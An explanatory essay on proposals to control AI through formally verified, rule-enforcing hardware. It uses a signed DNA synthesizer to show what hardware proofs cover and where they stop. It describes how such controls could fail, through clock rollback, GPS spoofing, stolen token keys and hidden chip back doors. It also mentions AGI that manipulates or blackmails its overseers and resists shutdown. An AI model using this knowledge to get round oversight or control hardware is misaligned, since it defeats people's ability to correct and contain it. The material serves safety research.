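# Demands for provably compliant hardware in provably safe AI proposals

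## What a proof about hardware covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or chip design meets a precise description of what it should do. A proof can cover every input, while testing only shows that a system worked on the inputs tried. The field took shape in the 1980s, and engineers have since applied it to processors, compilers and the cores of operating systems. Some AI safety researchers now want to use it as the basis for controlling powerful AI.

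In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people could use an AI they neither trust nor understand, so long as something they do trust checks a proof of safety before any action. Their reasoning is that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it was very hard. Because AI does harm only through actions in the world, they would put the checks inside the machines that act, such as drones, DNA synthesizers and the chips that run AI programs. The scheme therefore depends on the devices that do the checking, so Tegmark and Omohundro ask for provably compliant hardware, meaning physical devices that come with a proof that they meet a formal specification. Other researchers state correct hardware as an assumption, and critics doubt that a proof can establish anything about a physical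 object. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what people have proved about computers and what those proofs leave out.

### A rule for a DNA synthesizer

A DNA synthesizer builds strands of DNA to order. The user sends it a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and its controller operates pumps and valves to deliver the right chemical to the growing strand at each step. Most sequences are harmless, but some belong to dangerous viruses.

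Suppose the manufacturer fits a controller that runs a job only if the job carries a valid digital signature. A signature is a number that its maker computes from the message and a secret private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check it, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce one. A biosafety office, say, keeps the private key and signs the sequences it has reviewed. The rule for the machine fits on one line:

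∀s: Synthesizes(s) → Signed(s)

In words, the rule is that for every sequence s, if the machine synthesizes s, then the key holder signed s. This is a formal specification, a statement of what a system must or must not do that is exact enough for a computer to reason with. It is narrower than it looks, because a machine that never switches on satisfies it, as does one that runs a single signed job a thousand times, and it puts no limit on what the key holder may sign.

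Specifications of working devices are longer, though sometimes only slightly. In *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye (2024) built a signing device of the kind certificate authorities use, a small separate computer that holds a private key and signs messages with it. Its 40-line specification has one operation for loading keys and another for signing, but none that returns the key. The device that meets this specification took 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits.

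### Checking the proof

A machine-checked proof spells out every step in enough detail for a program, called a proof checker, to confirm each one. Checkers can be very small, and Tegmark and Omohundro point to one written in 300 lines of Python. De Moura (2025) notes that users of Lean, a widely used proof language, do not have to trust its standard checker, because they can export a proof and run it through independent checkers or write their own.

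Finding proofs used to take the most work, and AI has greatly reduced that work. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, Lee and Kang (2026) designed the processor, its specification and the key intermediate claims themselves, and left most of the proof writing to language model agents. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel coding agents moved a C compiler and its correctness proof from one proof language to another in six weeks. Engineers can therefore prove theorems about more of a system, but those proofs don't show whether the definitions in the theorems match the physical hardware. People who do this work tend to worry more about that match than about the proof checker. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a famous correctness proof, and its *What the Proofs Assume* advises doubters to look at the assumptions first, because those are much more likely to cause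 problems.

### From the specification down to the chip

Several layers separate the one-line rule from the machine in the laboratory. A useful example to follow through them is the requirement that the valves open only after the signature check has passed.

An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor offers to software. At this level, the requirement becomes a short sequence of commands that compare two values and jump past the valve code if they differ. Much of the research uses RISC-V, an instruction set that is free for anyone to use.

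The next level down is the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes the chip as registers, small stores of bits, and the logic that computes their next contents at every tick of the clock. At this level, the requirement specifies when the bit in the one register that drives the valve may flip. A synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other tools then place every gate and route every wire to produce the layout, the geometric pattern that goes to the factory. Somlo (2020), in *Toward a Trustable, Self-Hosting Computer System*, describes the same stages and notes that for an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire after manufacture, the tools produce a configuration file instead of a pattern for the factory.

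Every layer so far has been a description, a file that somebody could in principle reason about line by line. The manufactured chip is a piece of silicon, and the requirement now concerns a voltage on a strip of metal. The chip's surroundings include the power supply, the cable to the valve, the bottles, and anyone with a key to the room.

Mistakes can enter at each step. Athalye's examples from the upper layers are a C program that reads one element past the end of an array, a compiler that translates correct code wrongly, and a processor that mishandles certain sequences of instructions. Mistakes also arise between layers. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues observe in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021) that developers of neighbouring layers often work from subtly different assumptions about the interface they share.

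### Refinement

Refinement connects the layers. A lower layer refines the one above it if the upper layer allows all of the lower layer's externally visible behavior. The usual example, which also appears in *An Efficient Runtime Validation Framework based on the Theory of Refinement* (2017), compares a pipelined processor, which works on several instructions at once, with an instruction set that describes them one at a time.

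Lee and Kang write M₁ ⊑ M₂ for "M₁ refines M₂". To prove it, one finds a relation between the states of the two machines with two properties. Related states must look the same from outside. And for every step that M₁ takes, M₂ must have a matching step that leaves the two in related states again. If the machines start out related, they stay related however long they run, so the proof covers runs of any length without examining them one by one. Two further facts make the method practical:

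- If M₁ ⊑ M₂ and M₂ ⊑ M₃, then M₁ ⊑ M₃. Proofs about neighbouring layers join into one proof about the whole stack.
- If M₁ ⊑ M₂, then any larger system containing M₁ refines the same system with M₂ in its place. Engineers can prove a component once and afterwards reason with its simpler specification.

Lee and Kang proved that their processor design, with any number of cores, running any program for any length of time, produces only outcomes that RISC-V permits. For example, suppose one core stores 1 in location x and then 1 in location y, both of which started at 0, while another core reads y and then x. The second core could find the new value in y and the old value in x, because a fast core may carry out its second read before its first, and RISC-V permits this outcome. If x and y are the same location, RISC-V forbids reading the new value and then the old one, so the core has to notice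 that it read too early and discard the result. The theorem treats memory as an idealized component and leaves out caches. A tool translates the design into RTL, which Lee and Kang checked with test programs.

A processor that refines the instruction set can behave only in ways the instruction set permits. So if the synthesizer's program obeys the signature rule in every behaviour the instruction set permits, it also obeys the rule when it runs on that processor.

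A device can meet its functional specification and still leak a secret. Suppose it checks a PIN with the standard C routine for comparing text, which stops at the first wrong character. Every wrong guess gets the same error message, as the specification requires, but the response time reveals how many leading digits were right. Athalye therefore uses a stricter relation between device and specification, in which someone who can only query the specification must be able to imitate the device's signals exactly, at every clock cycle. If the timing depends on the secret, this imitation is impossible and the proof fails.

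### Where the proofs stop

*Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) links a program's specification to a hardware description through a chain of proofs. It starts with a mathematical definition of counting the words in a text. It then proves that a program meets this definition, that the compiler preserves the program's meaning, that the machine code runs properly on the instruction set of a small processor called Silver, and that Silver's Verilog description implements that instruction set. These proofs combine into a single theorem that if the right code and input are in memory at the start and the surrounding components behave as modelled, the circuit eventually halts with the correct count or runs out of memory partway through its output. Silver is slow, taking about four hours to compile a one-line program.

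The trusted computing base is everything outside the proof that must work for the guarantee to hold. *seL4 is verified on RISC-V!* (2020), a post on the blog microkerneldude, describes it as the part with "no Plan B if it fails". In a chain of proofs like the one for Silver, it excludes the middle layers, since a mistake in the definition of the instruction set would make the proof above or the proof below fail. Erbsen's *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components* recommends building systems this way because it is very hard to write a correct specification for one component in isolation. The trusted computing base still includes the top specification, the bottom layer and the proof checker. For Lööw and colleagues, the bottom layer was the tool that turns Verilog into a chip configuration, the FPGA, the memory module, some connecting circuitry, and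 a Python script that loaded the memory.

Assumptions can also contradict each other, which no laboratory test would show. When the team tried to prove that Silver met the assumptions behind an earlier theorem about their compiler, they found such a contradiction. If nothing can satisfy A, a theorem of the form "if A, then B" is true but gives no guarantee, and a proof checker still accepts it. The error was easy to fix, but it had reached the compiler's main theorem.

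Other proofs stop above the hardware. The seL4 proof covers the kernel's C code and, on some processors, its binary code. It assumes that the hardware works as modelled, has not been tampered with, and runs within its operating conditions. It also leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Joining a compiler proof to a processor proof is still unusual. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) offers a definition of the instruction set that both kinds of proof can use, and lists verifying a real-world processor against it as future work.

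*Lutsig* (2021), a Verilog compiler with its own correctness proof, can extend a theorem about RTL to the netlist. Most projects switch to ordinary engineering tools before they reach the netlist. *CktFormalizer* (2026) pairs Lean proofs with automatic checks on the RTL, but changes made after synthesis, the timing of individual gates and stray electrical effects all need separate verification. Chip companies check these things with tools whose results do not fit into a proof like Silver's.

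A security claim must also specify an adversary class, which is the set of attackers, with stated abilities, that the claim covers. Athalye's attacker has taken over the computer to which the signing device is connected, and can set every input wire and read every output wire at every clock cycle. This attacker is stronger than most hackers who break into a server. But the class excludes anyone who physically attacks the device, such as a technician who opens it with a screwdriver, and anyone who measures its power use, temperature or radio emissions.

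### What the synthesizer's rule depends on

In a proof, the model defines what "Synthesizes(s)" means. If the model ends at the controller's output pins, the term means that the controller sends out the valve commands for s. In the laboratory, it means that a strand with the sequence s ends up in a tube. For the rule to hold in the laboratory, all of the following must be true.

- The software checks the signature on exactly the bytes that it then runs, it starts up in the right state, and no other component can overwrite the job in memory between the check and the run. Something close to this exists. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, verified a small server that flips one bit in response to authenticated network messages; read the bit as "valves may open" and it is a fair part of the controller. The proof by Erbsen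 and colleagues covers all the software down to machine code, and the only verification tool they trust is the core of one proof checker.
- Nobody can forge signatures. Cryptographers justify this by assuming that certain computations are infeasible.
- The chip does what its RTL describes. That takes in the synthesis and layout tools, the factory, and a supply voltage and temperature within the range the designers planned for.
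- The key store holds the right public key. This key need not be secret, but anyone who can replace it can sign their own jobs. The private key is elsewhere, with the key holder, and it does have to stay secret.
- The motors and valves respond to this controller only, and the bottles contain what their labels state. If someone swaps the A and C bottles, the machine runs a signed job correctly and produces a strand that nobody signed.
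- The building keeps out people who would open the case and connect the valves to a laptop. Otherwise the software, the chip and the keys can all be in perfect order and the machine will still make whatever the intruder likes.

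## The case for requiring proven hardware

The intruder who connects the valves to a laptop doesn't exploit a mistake in the synthesizer's software, so no further proof about that software would stop him. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, conclude that the proof must also cover the hardware. Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI with almost any goal gains from acquiring resources, copying itself and staying switched on. He and Tegmark want protection against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that thinks about as well as people do or better, whether it acts by itself or for a malicious person. They want the protection to hold even if the AGI is cleverer than everyone who designed the protection.

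### Code, contracts and machines

Their broadest term, "provably compliant system", covers any system that provably meets certain formal specifications, whether it consists of hardware, software, social arrangements or a mixture of these.

Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it satisfies a stated specification. George Necula proposed it in the 1990s for modest properties such as type safety, which rules out errors like treating text as a memory address. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use it for much more demanding properties, because they expect AI to find proofs that are too long and complicated for people to find.

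A provable contract is secure hardware that permits an action only after checking that it complies with a formal rule. The idea generalizes the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes a payment when certain conditions hold. In Omohundro's later essay *Regulating AGI*, a participant proposes an action and supplies a proof that it meets the contract's terms. The contract checks the proof and carries out the action if and only if the proof is valid. The synthesizer that runs only signed jobs has a very simple contract of this sort, with a signature in place of a proof.

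A provable meta-contract governs how other contracts are created and changed. It might set a voting procedure or make every contract obey local law. For the synthesizer, it could require three of five biosafety offices to agree before anyone replaces the public key.

GPUs, the chips that train and run most large AI models, are the clearest example of how these pieces fit together. When a data centre wants to run a new program on a compliant GPU, the program comes with a proof that it meets the GPU's specification. A proof checker tests whether the proof is valid for that particular program, and the GPU won't run the program if it isn't. Large programs can consist of packages and subroutines with their own proofs. The operating system can record which proofs it has checked, so each program needs checking only once.

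Tegmark and Omohundro write that these restrictions are like laws of physics to the software, and that a program can no more break them than an engineer can build a perpetual motion machine. They add that if our universe were a computer simulation that ruled out faster-than-light travel, nobody inside could do it, however clever they were. The comparison works well for a program that can only act inside the GPU. But a person with access to the GPU's circuits is in much the same position as the owner of the computer running the simulation, who could rewrite its laws.

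Under the proposal, most of the powerful programs on these chips would not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models are considered too messy to verify. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary code with a proof. According to the proposal, this need not reduce performance, because neural networks are good at learning since training can improve them in many small steps, and that advantage no longer matters once the algorithm exists. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described a toy example in which he and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted Python code from it, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly.

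Training is a problem for this plan. The GPUs are supposed to run only proven programs, but McCluskey (2023), in a review also titled *Provably Safe AI*, points out that a new network has to run during training, before anyone can have proved anything about it. As a solution, he considers a proof that nothing about the network can leave the training run except through the process that checks its safety. He says this is beyond his expertise but doesn't rule out that a later AI could manage it. Such a proof would have to cover every route by which information can leave a data centre, so this solution demands more of the hardware.

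### Two definitions of compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro define provably compliant hardware in the body of their paper as "physical hardware whose operation is governed by a Provable Contract", and in a table of terms as "hardware provably meeting certain formal specifications". The table's examples are a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key, a plane that won't fly into buildings, and a GPU that won't accept code without a proof.

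The two definitions classify some machines differently. A manufacturer might add a commercial security chip that checks signatures to an ordinary DNA synthesizer. If we assume the chip is secure, the synthesizer is compliant hardware under the definition in the text, because a contract governs what it does, even if nobody has proved anything about the chip, the motors or the wiring between them. The definition in the table requires a proof that the synthesizer meets its rule. Conversely, a mechanical lock with a proof that only the right key opens it could meet the table's definition but not the text's, because it contains nothing that checks proofs or signatures.

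The text's definition is also circular if used as a foundation. Compliant hardware is hardware under a contract, a contract is secure hardware that checks a rule, and "secure" is not defined. If "secure" means proven, somebody has to prove something about a physical device before the first contract can exist. If it means tested by competent engineers, the contracts rest on the kind of evidence that the text treats as inadequate everywhere else.

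Their other remarks favour the stricter reading. They write that security against a hostile AGI requires provably compliant hardware with precise proofs, and that the contracts protecting sensitive devices must run on it. They are slightly more cautious about the hardware that checks the proofs, saying that "ideally its design will be provably safe against specified levels of attack". This leaves open how a proof about the design would apply to the device that the factory delivers.

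### Why the checker needs a proof too

The argument for proven hardware begins with the attacker's likely skill. Tegmark and Omohundro expect every AGI to break into systems at least as well as the best human hackers. By 2025, Omohundro could cite language model agents that had found 15 previously unknown flaws in the latest versions of large software projects. An attacker who searches for flaws can make use of even those that no customer would ever run into.

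The usual safeguards look weak against this attacker. Developers train models to behave well by rewarding answers that people prefer, but the paper cites a result that any such training that reduces bad behaviour without eliminating it leaves the model open to adversarial prompts. Developers also lose control of their models. Somebody leaked one of Meta's language models within a week of the company sharing it with academic researchers. The paper also argues that putting people in charge of dangerous decisions doesn't solve the problem, because an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them.

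Testing can reveal flaws, but it cannot show that there are none. If the synthesizer rejects a million test jobs with invalid signatures, that is good evidence that it will reject invalid jobs from careless customers, but much weaker evidence that it will stop an attacker who has read the code and is looking for a malformed message that confuses the signature check. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, whose founders include cryptographers, gives the same reason for wanting to design safety in from the start. Tegmark and Omohundro add that they would trust only proof absolutely, because an adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs.

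Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so a blind search for a 200-bit proof has about 2²⁰⁰ candidates, or roughly 10⁶⁰. If the proof splits into two separate 100-bit halves, the search has 2¹⁰⁰ + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ candidates, or roughly 10³⁰. Real proofs are much longer and AI systems don't search blindly, but this reduction is why breaking a problem into smaller claims helps so much. Checking a proof takes time proportional to its length, so people need to write only the specification and the checker themselves.

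The checker, however, is a program running on a chip, and its output is a voltage on a wire. An attacker who can change that voltage doesn't need a proof. The attacker will look for flaws in the chip, and tests cannot show that there are none. The argument against relying on testing alone for software therefore applies to hardware too, and proponents conclude that physical security must be provable to withstand a superintelligent adversary.

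This last step also assumes that a proof about hardware can do for a device what a proof about software does for a program. Tegmark and Omohundro treat this as a research goal. Much of computer science assumes that one can describe information processing without mentioning the material that carries it out, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend that idea to locks, motors and DNA synthesizers.

Omohundro later argued that much less hardware needs a proof. An untrusted AGI in an untrusted country can solve a precisely stated problem on untrusted chips and send back the answer with a proof that it is correct. Only the hardware that checks and uses the result has to be secure. He also recommends designs in which only part of the hardware has to be trustworthy, as with blockchains, because a device is much harder to secure when the adversary physically possesses it.

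For the synthesizer, this narrowing helps a great deal. The company that designs a sequence can use whatever computers it likes, because the proof has to cover only the machine that makes the strand. The narrowing doesn't help someone who wants to control what an AI does on the distant chips. A correct answer with a valid proof does not show what else those chips were computing, or to whom they sent the results. Anyone who wants to limit which AI programs run at all still needs every powerful GPU to be trustworthy.

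### Does a missing proof mean that an attack exists?

Tegmark and Omohundro have a stronger argument, which they use to support their claim that proof is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. It starts from Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, a different result from his better-known incompleteness theorems. Write T for a set of axioms and φ for a statement. A model of T is any structure, real or imaginary, in which all the axioms are true. For the standard logic known as first-order logic, the theorem is

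T ⊢ φ if and only if φ is true in every model of T,

where T ⊢ φ means that a proof of φ from T exists. So if φ has no proof, it is false in at least one model. Let T describe a computer and let φ state that it never does anything unsafe. The authors reason that, since even the largest computers have finitely many states, a missing proof means that there must be a way to violate the safety property. A powerful enough AGI may find it, and a malicious one will exploit it.

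The finite number of states matters more than the paper explains. If a machine has unlimited memory, the model in which φ fails can include moments of time that come after all the ordinary moments 1, 2, 3 and so on. φ may fail only at one of those extra moments, which no run of the actual machine ever reaches.

The claim that a system has either a proof of safety or an attack is correct for a finite machine whose axioms settle which steps it can take from each state. If the machine has N states, it can reach any reachable state within N − 1 steps, because a longer path visits some state twice and one can cut out the loop. In principle, somebody could therefore list every reachable state. The list is a proof of safety if it contains no unsafe state. Otherwise, the path to an unsafe state is an attack.

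But the proof or the attack may be infeasible to find. A device with one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and therefore 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Engineers avoid listing them by finding a short property that every step preserves, such as "the valve bit is 1 only if the last signature check succeeded". Such a property often exists, but not always. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't mean that none exists, as McCluskey also notes. The attacker's search may be as hopeless as the defender's.

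The synthesizer's signature rule cannot be proved in its strict form, which says that the machine makes only what the key holder signed. If signatures are 512 bits long, an intruder could choose 512 bits at random and happen to hit a valid signature. This possibility makes the strict claim false in the finite model, even though nobody will ever make such a lucky guess. Cryptographers prove a weaker claim, that an attacker with a stated amount of computing power has at most a tiny probability of success, provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard. Tegmark and Omohundro ask for hardware proofs in this style, but for any device that relies on signatures, such a proof replaces their "provably impossible" with "extremely improbable, if the assumption holds".

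With physical devices, the larger problem is that the axioms may not settle how the device behaves. Suppose the axioms state that the synthesizer's valve is closed below 1.0 volt and open above 2.0 volts, but don't cover the range between, and that the controller holds the wire somewhere below 1.2 volts when it rejects a job. The statement "the valve stays closed after a rejection" then has no proof, and by Gödel's completeness theorem there is a model in which it fails, such as a synthesizer whose valve opens at 1.1 volts. The valve in the laboratory may stay closed up to 1.5 volts, in which case the statement is true of that valve but can't be proved from the axioms. An engineer can measure the valve and add an axiom that makes the statement provable, but the proof then depends on the measurement.

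A verifier can also reject a safe system because it deliberately uses a rough description. In the discussion below *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro explains that proofs about hardware need not simulate it exactly. They work with enclosures, ranges that certainly contain the actual behaviour. Computer scientists call such a description a sound abstraction, a simplified model that allows for everything the detailed system can do. Omohundro illustrates the drawback with the function f(x) = x − x, where x is between 0 and 1. Simple interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both x's are the same number, so it places the result between −1 and 1, although the result is always 0. If safety required f(x) to stay below 0.5, a verifier using this method could not prove it and would reject a safe system until somebody applied a more precise method.

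An adversary makes these gaps more serious than they would be in ordinary engineering. Omohundro notes that mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but someone who interferes with the beams' manufacture can make those models false. Likewise, someone who can swap the synthesizer's valve can install the one that opens at 1.1 volts. Omohundro therefore wants formal models to include the ways their own assumptions could fail.

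The completeness theorem therefore supports a weaker conclusion about physical devices than the authors draw from it. Without a proof, nobody has shown that the axioms rule out a violation. For a nuclear weapon, that may well be reason enough not to rely on the device. This rule is cautious, but it also rejects safe devices that nobody has managed to prove safe.

### Chips that expire, stay put or run out

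Tegmark and Omohundro propose several uses for hardware that enforces rules on AI. One, which they call mortal AI, is to give a program a built-in expiry date after which compliant chips will not run it. These chips need a trustworthy clock, since anyone who can set the clock back can keep the program running.

Geofenced AI would run only in permitted places. Its chip would contain a GPS module and rules about where it may operate. The authors think this could provably prevent proliferation, but the guarantee also depends on the satellite signals the GPS module uses to work out its position. A chip that does every calculation correctly will still get its location wrong if someone nearby transmits convincing false signals. The authors list provably valid sensors among the unsolved problems and suggest checking several sensors against each other.

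Throttled AI would need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running, an idea the paper credits to Anthony Aguirre. Each token could be a signed message that grants one numbered chip an hour of work. The chip would check the signature, confirm that it had not used the token before, add an hour to its allowance and stop when the allowance ran out. Without the chip number, a data centre could copy one token to all its chips. In the paper's version, a regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them across its hardware.

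If the tokens also expire soon after issue, nobody can stockpile them, and the supply becomes a kill switch. When the issuer stops sending tokens, every AI system that depends on them halts. The paper compares this to laboratory bacteria that scientists breed to need a rare chemical, so they die if they escape. McCluskey considers the scheme a good start for AI near human level, because the AI runs out of computing power unless people cooperate.

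The drawback is that so much depends on the issuer of the tokens. Someone who stole the signing key could keep forbidden systems running, and anyone who could block the tokens could shut down permitted ones. The paper warns that giving small groups of people great power makes them targets, and the issuer would be such a group. A meta-contract could require several parties to agree, but this would slow the response in an emergency.

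Other people have since worked on chips that enforce rules, with less emphasis on proof. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, written for the think tank IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple propose building mechanisms into AI chips that provide reliable evidence about how people develop and use AI, and that block some misuse outright. They favor hardware because purely cryptographic methods still require an extreme amount of computation for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* describes a demonstration that the institute, whose president is Tegmark, built with the startup Mithril Security. In it, the owner of a valuable AI model leases the model to a customer who runs it on their own machines. Secure enclaves, protected areas that keep data away from the rest of the computer, are meant to stop the customer from reading the model's weights.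 Such a system can fit the looser definition of compliant hardware if one trusts the enclave.

Signed DNA synthesis is part of a larger scheme against bioterrorism. Tegmark and Omohundro consider terrorists who use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Their scheme would put a contract at every stage. The design software would refuse unsafe designs, GPUs would refuse uncertified programs, chip factories would not sell GPUs without safety checks, and neither synthesizers nor drones would operate without a proof of safety. Because the terrorists would have to get past every barrier, the barriers would be useful even without proofs, so the argument supports rule-enforcing hardware in general, whether or not anyone can prove it correct.

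Safety is also hard to define. A commenter on McCluskey's review objects that nobody knows how to define "virus", "terrorist" or "help" as a mathematical property of an AI program's inputs and outputs. In the same discussion, Omohundro agrees that choosing the rules is difficult and expects the first ones to be digitally checkable versions of rules that people already follow, such as the US Centers for Disease Control's rules for biohazard laboratories. Requiring a signature on a DNA sequence avoids the need for a definition by leaving the judgement to a person, but people are the part of the system that the authors expect an AGI to manipulate.

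### What to protect first, and what was missing

Tegmark and Omohundro would first require proven hardware for nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. They repeat a report that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. They would then extend the requirement to the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make them and the factories' supply chains. Control of this sector could also limit how fast the most advanced AI develops. The factories matter largely because the rules on a GPU bind only that GPU, so the scheme fails if someone can buy equally powerful chips without them.

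Enforcement would resemble drug regulation. A company has to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a medicine, and the developer of a potentially harmful AI would have to meet agreed safety standards before deploying it. But the hardware itself would enforce those standards, because the law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful chips to supply chips that won't run programs without a proof of compliance. The paper acknowledges that the scheme could be very expensive. It compares the cost with the size of the world economy, 105 trillion dollars in 2023, and asks whether survival is worth 1 trillion dollars, or 50 trillion.

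In "Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI" (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro acknowledge that some of the components did not yet exist. Their list of research problems includes a formal framework for compliant hardware to match the one for software. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that the challenge is to bound the approximation error and turn it into a bound on behaviour. They also ask for formal models of tamper detection, hardware that is easier to inspect, and networks of contracts that keep working when an attacker destroys some of the devices. AI that could verify code without human help did not exist in 2023 either.

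The last of these gaps has narrowed the most. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested whether language models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification system for Rust, and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Lee and Kang's processor, for which language model agents wrote most of the proofs, shows that the gains extend to chip designs. These gains have done less for the framework meant to connect a design to a physical device, because better proof-finding doesn't supply the axioms.

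### How the authors' aims have shifted

Tegmark made the strongest statement soon after the paper, in a December 2023 talk. He said that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, and he proposed making AGI illegal unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds. Both men later co-authored a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024).

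Omohundro kept physics and proof as his two foundations, and his seminar abstract *Provable AI Safety* (2024) adds that the approach will need many new ideas. He aimed to make AI's surroundings safe, whatever the AI itself was like. Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay describes infrastructure that AI cannot successfully attack and that grows piece by piece, so that takeover becomes harder as the secure part expands. They say replacing today's insecure hardware is a much larger project than replacing its software. They propose starting with tamper-evident sensors, secure memory and verifiable computing units, initially to show that hardware with provable security properties can be built at all.

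In the discussion below the essay, Omohundro wrote that without a provably unbreakable hardware layer, nobody could completely trust that social contracts would be carried out as written. One commenter thought the programme would need the equivalent of a five-to-ten-year Manhattan Project, too long for the AI timelines the essay assumed. Omohundro answered that if AI advanced that fast, it would do most of the work.

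On the popular science programme StarTalk, in *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, Omohundro argued that controls have to be in the chips. Anyone can download powerful open models, so rules that only responsible developers follow will not be enough. He thinks people will need AI to design the chips, and he wants a proof of their properties because an AI that acts on its own goals might hide a back door in the design. Such a proof covers only the properties in the specification. If the specification covers what the chip does with unsigned programs but not what it transmits by radio, a back door that uses the radio can pass the check.

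Tegmark has since put more of his effort into verified software. In another talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed using the most powerful neural networks to produce verified programs instead of deploying the networks themselves. He compared this to asking an expert who has invented a new way to fly a rocket to write it down as code that others can verify, rather than putting the expert at the controls. He conjectured that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into such code. His example was the messaging app Signal, which his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were verifying. The plan still assumes a computer that runs the verified code correctly, but the talk covered only software.

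The same is true of Tegmark (2026), *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, a set of slides that he and the foundation presented in Paris in April. In their project, people write the specifications and coding agents can write the proofs. The tools also display every unproved step and axiom in a proof, with a reason for each, so that users can see what they are trusting. But the tools find only assumptions written into the proof files, so they will list the assumption that the processor in a user's phone works as its manual describes only if somebody has stated it there.

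## The case for stating hardware as an assumption

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the broader proposal that Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored, requires a mathematical description of the chip and of everything else that matters to safety, and a guarantee that holds if the description is right. It does not require a proof about the chip, so a developer can assume that the processor works as its manual describes and prove things about the rest of the system.

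### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their family of approaches guaranteed safe AI (GS AI). It has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier works out whether, or how probably, the AI meets the specification in the world that the model describes. Under their Definition 3.1, a system is GS AI if these components give it a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three criteria:

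- The specification encodes the risks that society accepts, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof qualifies. So does an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as the computer runs for longer.
- The world model covers all future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of allowing too much.

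The last criterion can require the world model to include hardware. If the DNA synthesizer's specification is about the strand in the tube, the world model has to include the valves, because they affect the strand. The manufacturer can leave the valves out by writing a specification about the controller's output pins, but then the guarantee is no longer about DNA.

An appendix gives the formal version. A world model is a function

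m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

which takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the true probabilities. If nobody knows how the synthesizer's valve behaves between 1.0 and 2.0 volts, then for a wire at 1.1 volts m returns a set that includes both "the valve stays closed" and "the valve opens", and the verifier has to allow for both.

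The AI system is a policy π, which chooses actions based on past observations and actions. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nothing forbidden happens. The verifier computes or estimates this score and may return a range. The system qualifies if the result lies within a permissible set.

Suppose the valve maker's data show only that a closed valve leaks with a probability between 0 and 10⁻⁸ per job. The verifier then calculates that the probability of no leaks over 1,000 jobs is between about 0.99999 and 1. If the regulator requires at least 0.9999, the machine passes. Nobody has proved anything about the valve, and if the maker tested an unusually good batch, the maker's range is wrong.

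### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

- **Level 0:** There is no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the AI.
- **Level 1:** A trained simulator, whose inner workings nobody can read, serves as the model.
- **Level 2:** Machine learning produces a generator of causal models with probabilities. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have already written, for example in the scientific literature.
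- **Level 3:** Human experts have fully audited the causal models, which machine learning may have helped to write.
- **Level 4:** The model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** There is no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

One system can mix levels. An engineer who reviews the valve's datasheet and adds it to the model is working at about Level 3. Deriving the valve's behaviour from the physics of its spring and magnet would be Level 4. For people and other things too complex to predict, the authors suggest that the model list a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check every one. The synthesizer's model could treat its operator as someone who may submit any job at any time. If the model also let the operator rewire the valves, the signature rule would fail and the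 verifier would report it.

The remark that one might model sensors at Level 5 is puzzling. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a room at 20 degrees does so because of facts about this world. Mathematical facts, by contrast, hold in every possible world, for instance that the median of three readings lies between the lowest and the highest. That is useful for combining sensors, but it doesn't show that any of them is accurate.

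### What the paper assumes and what it wants proved

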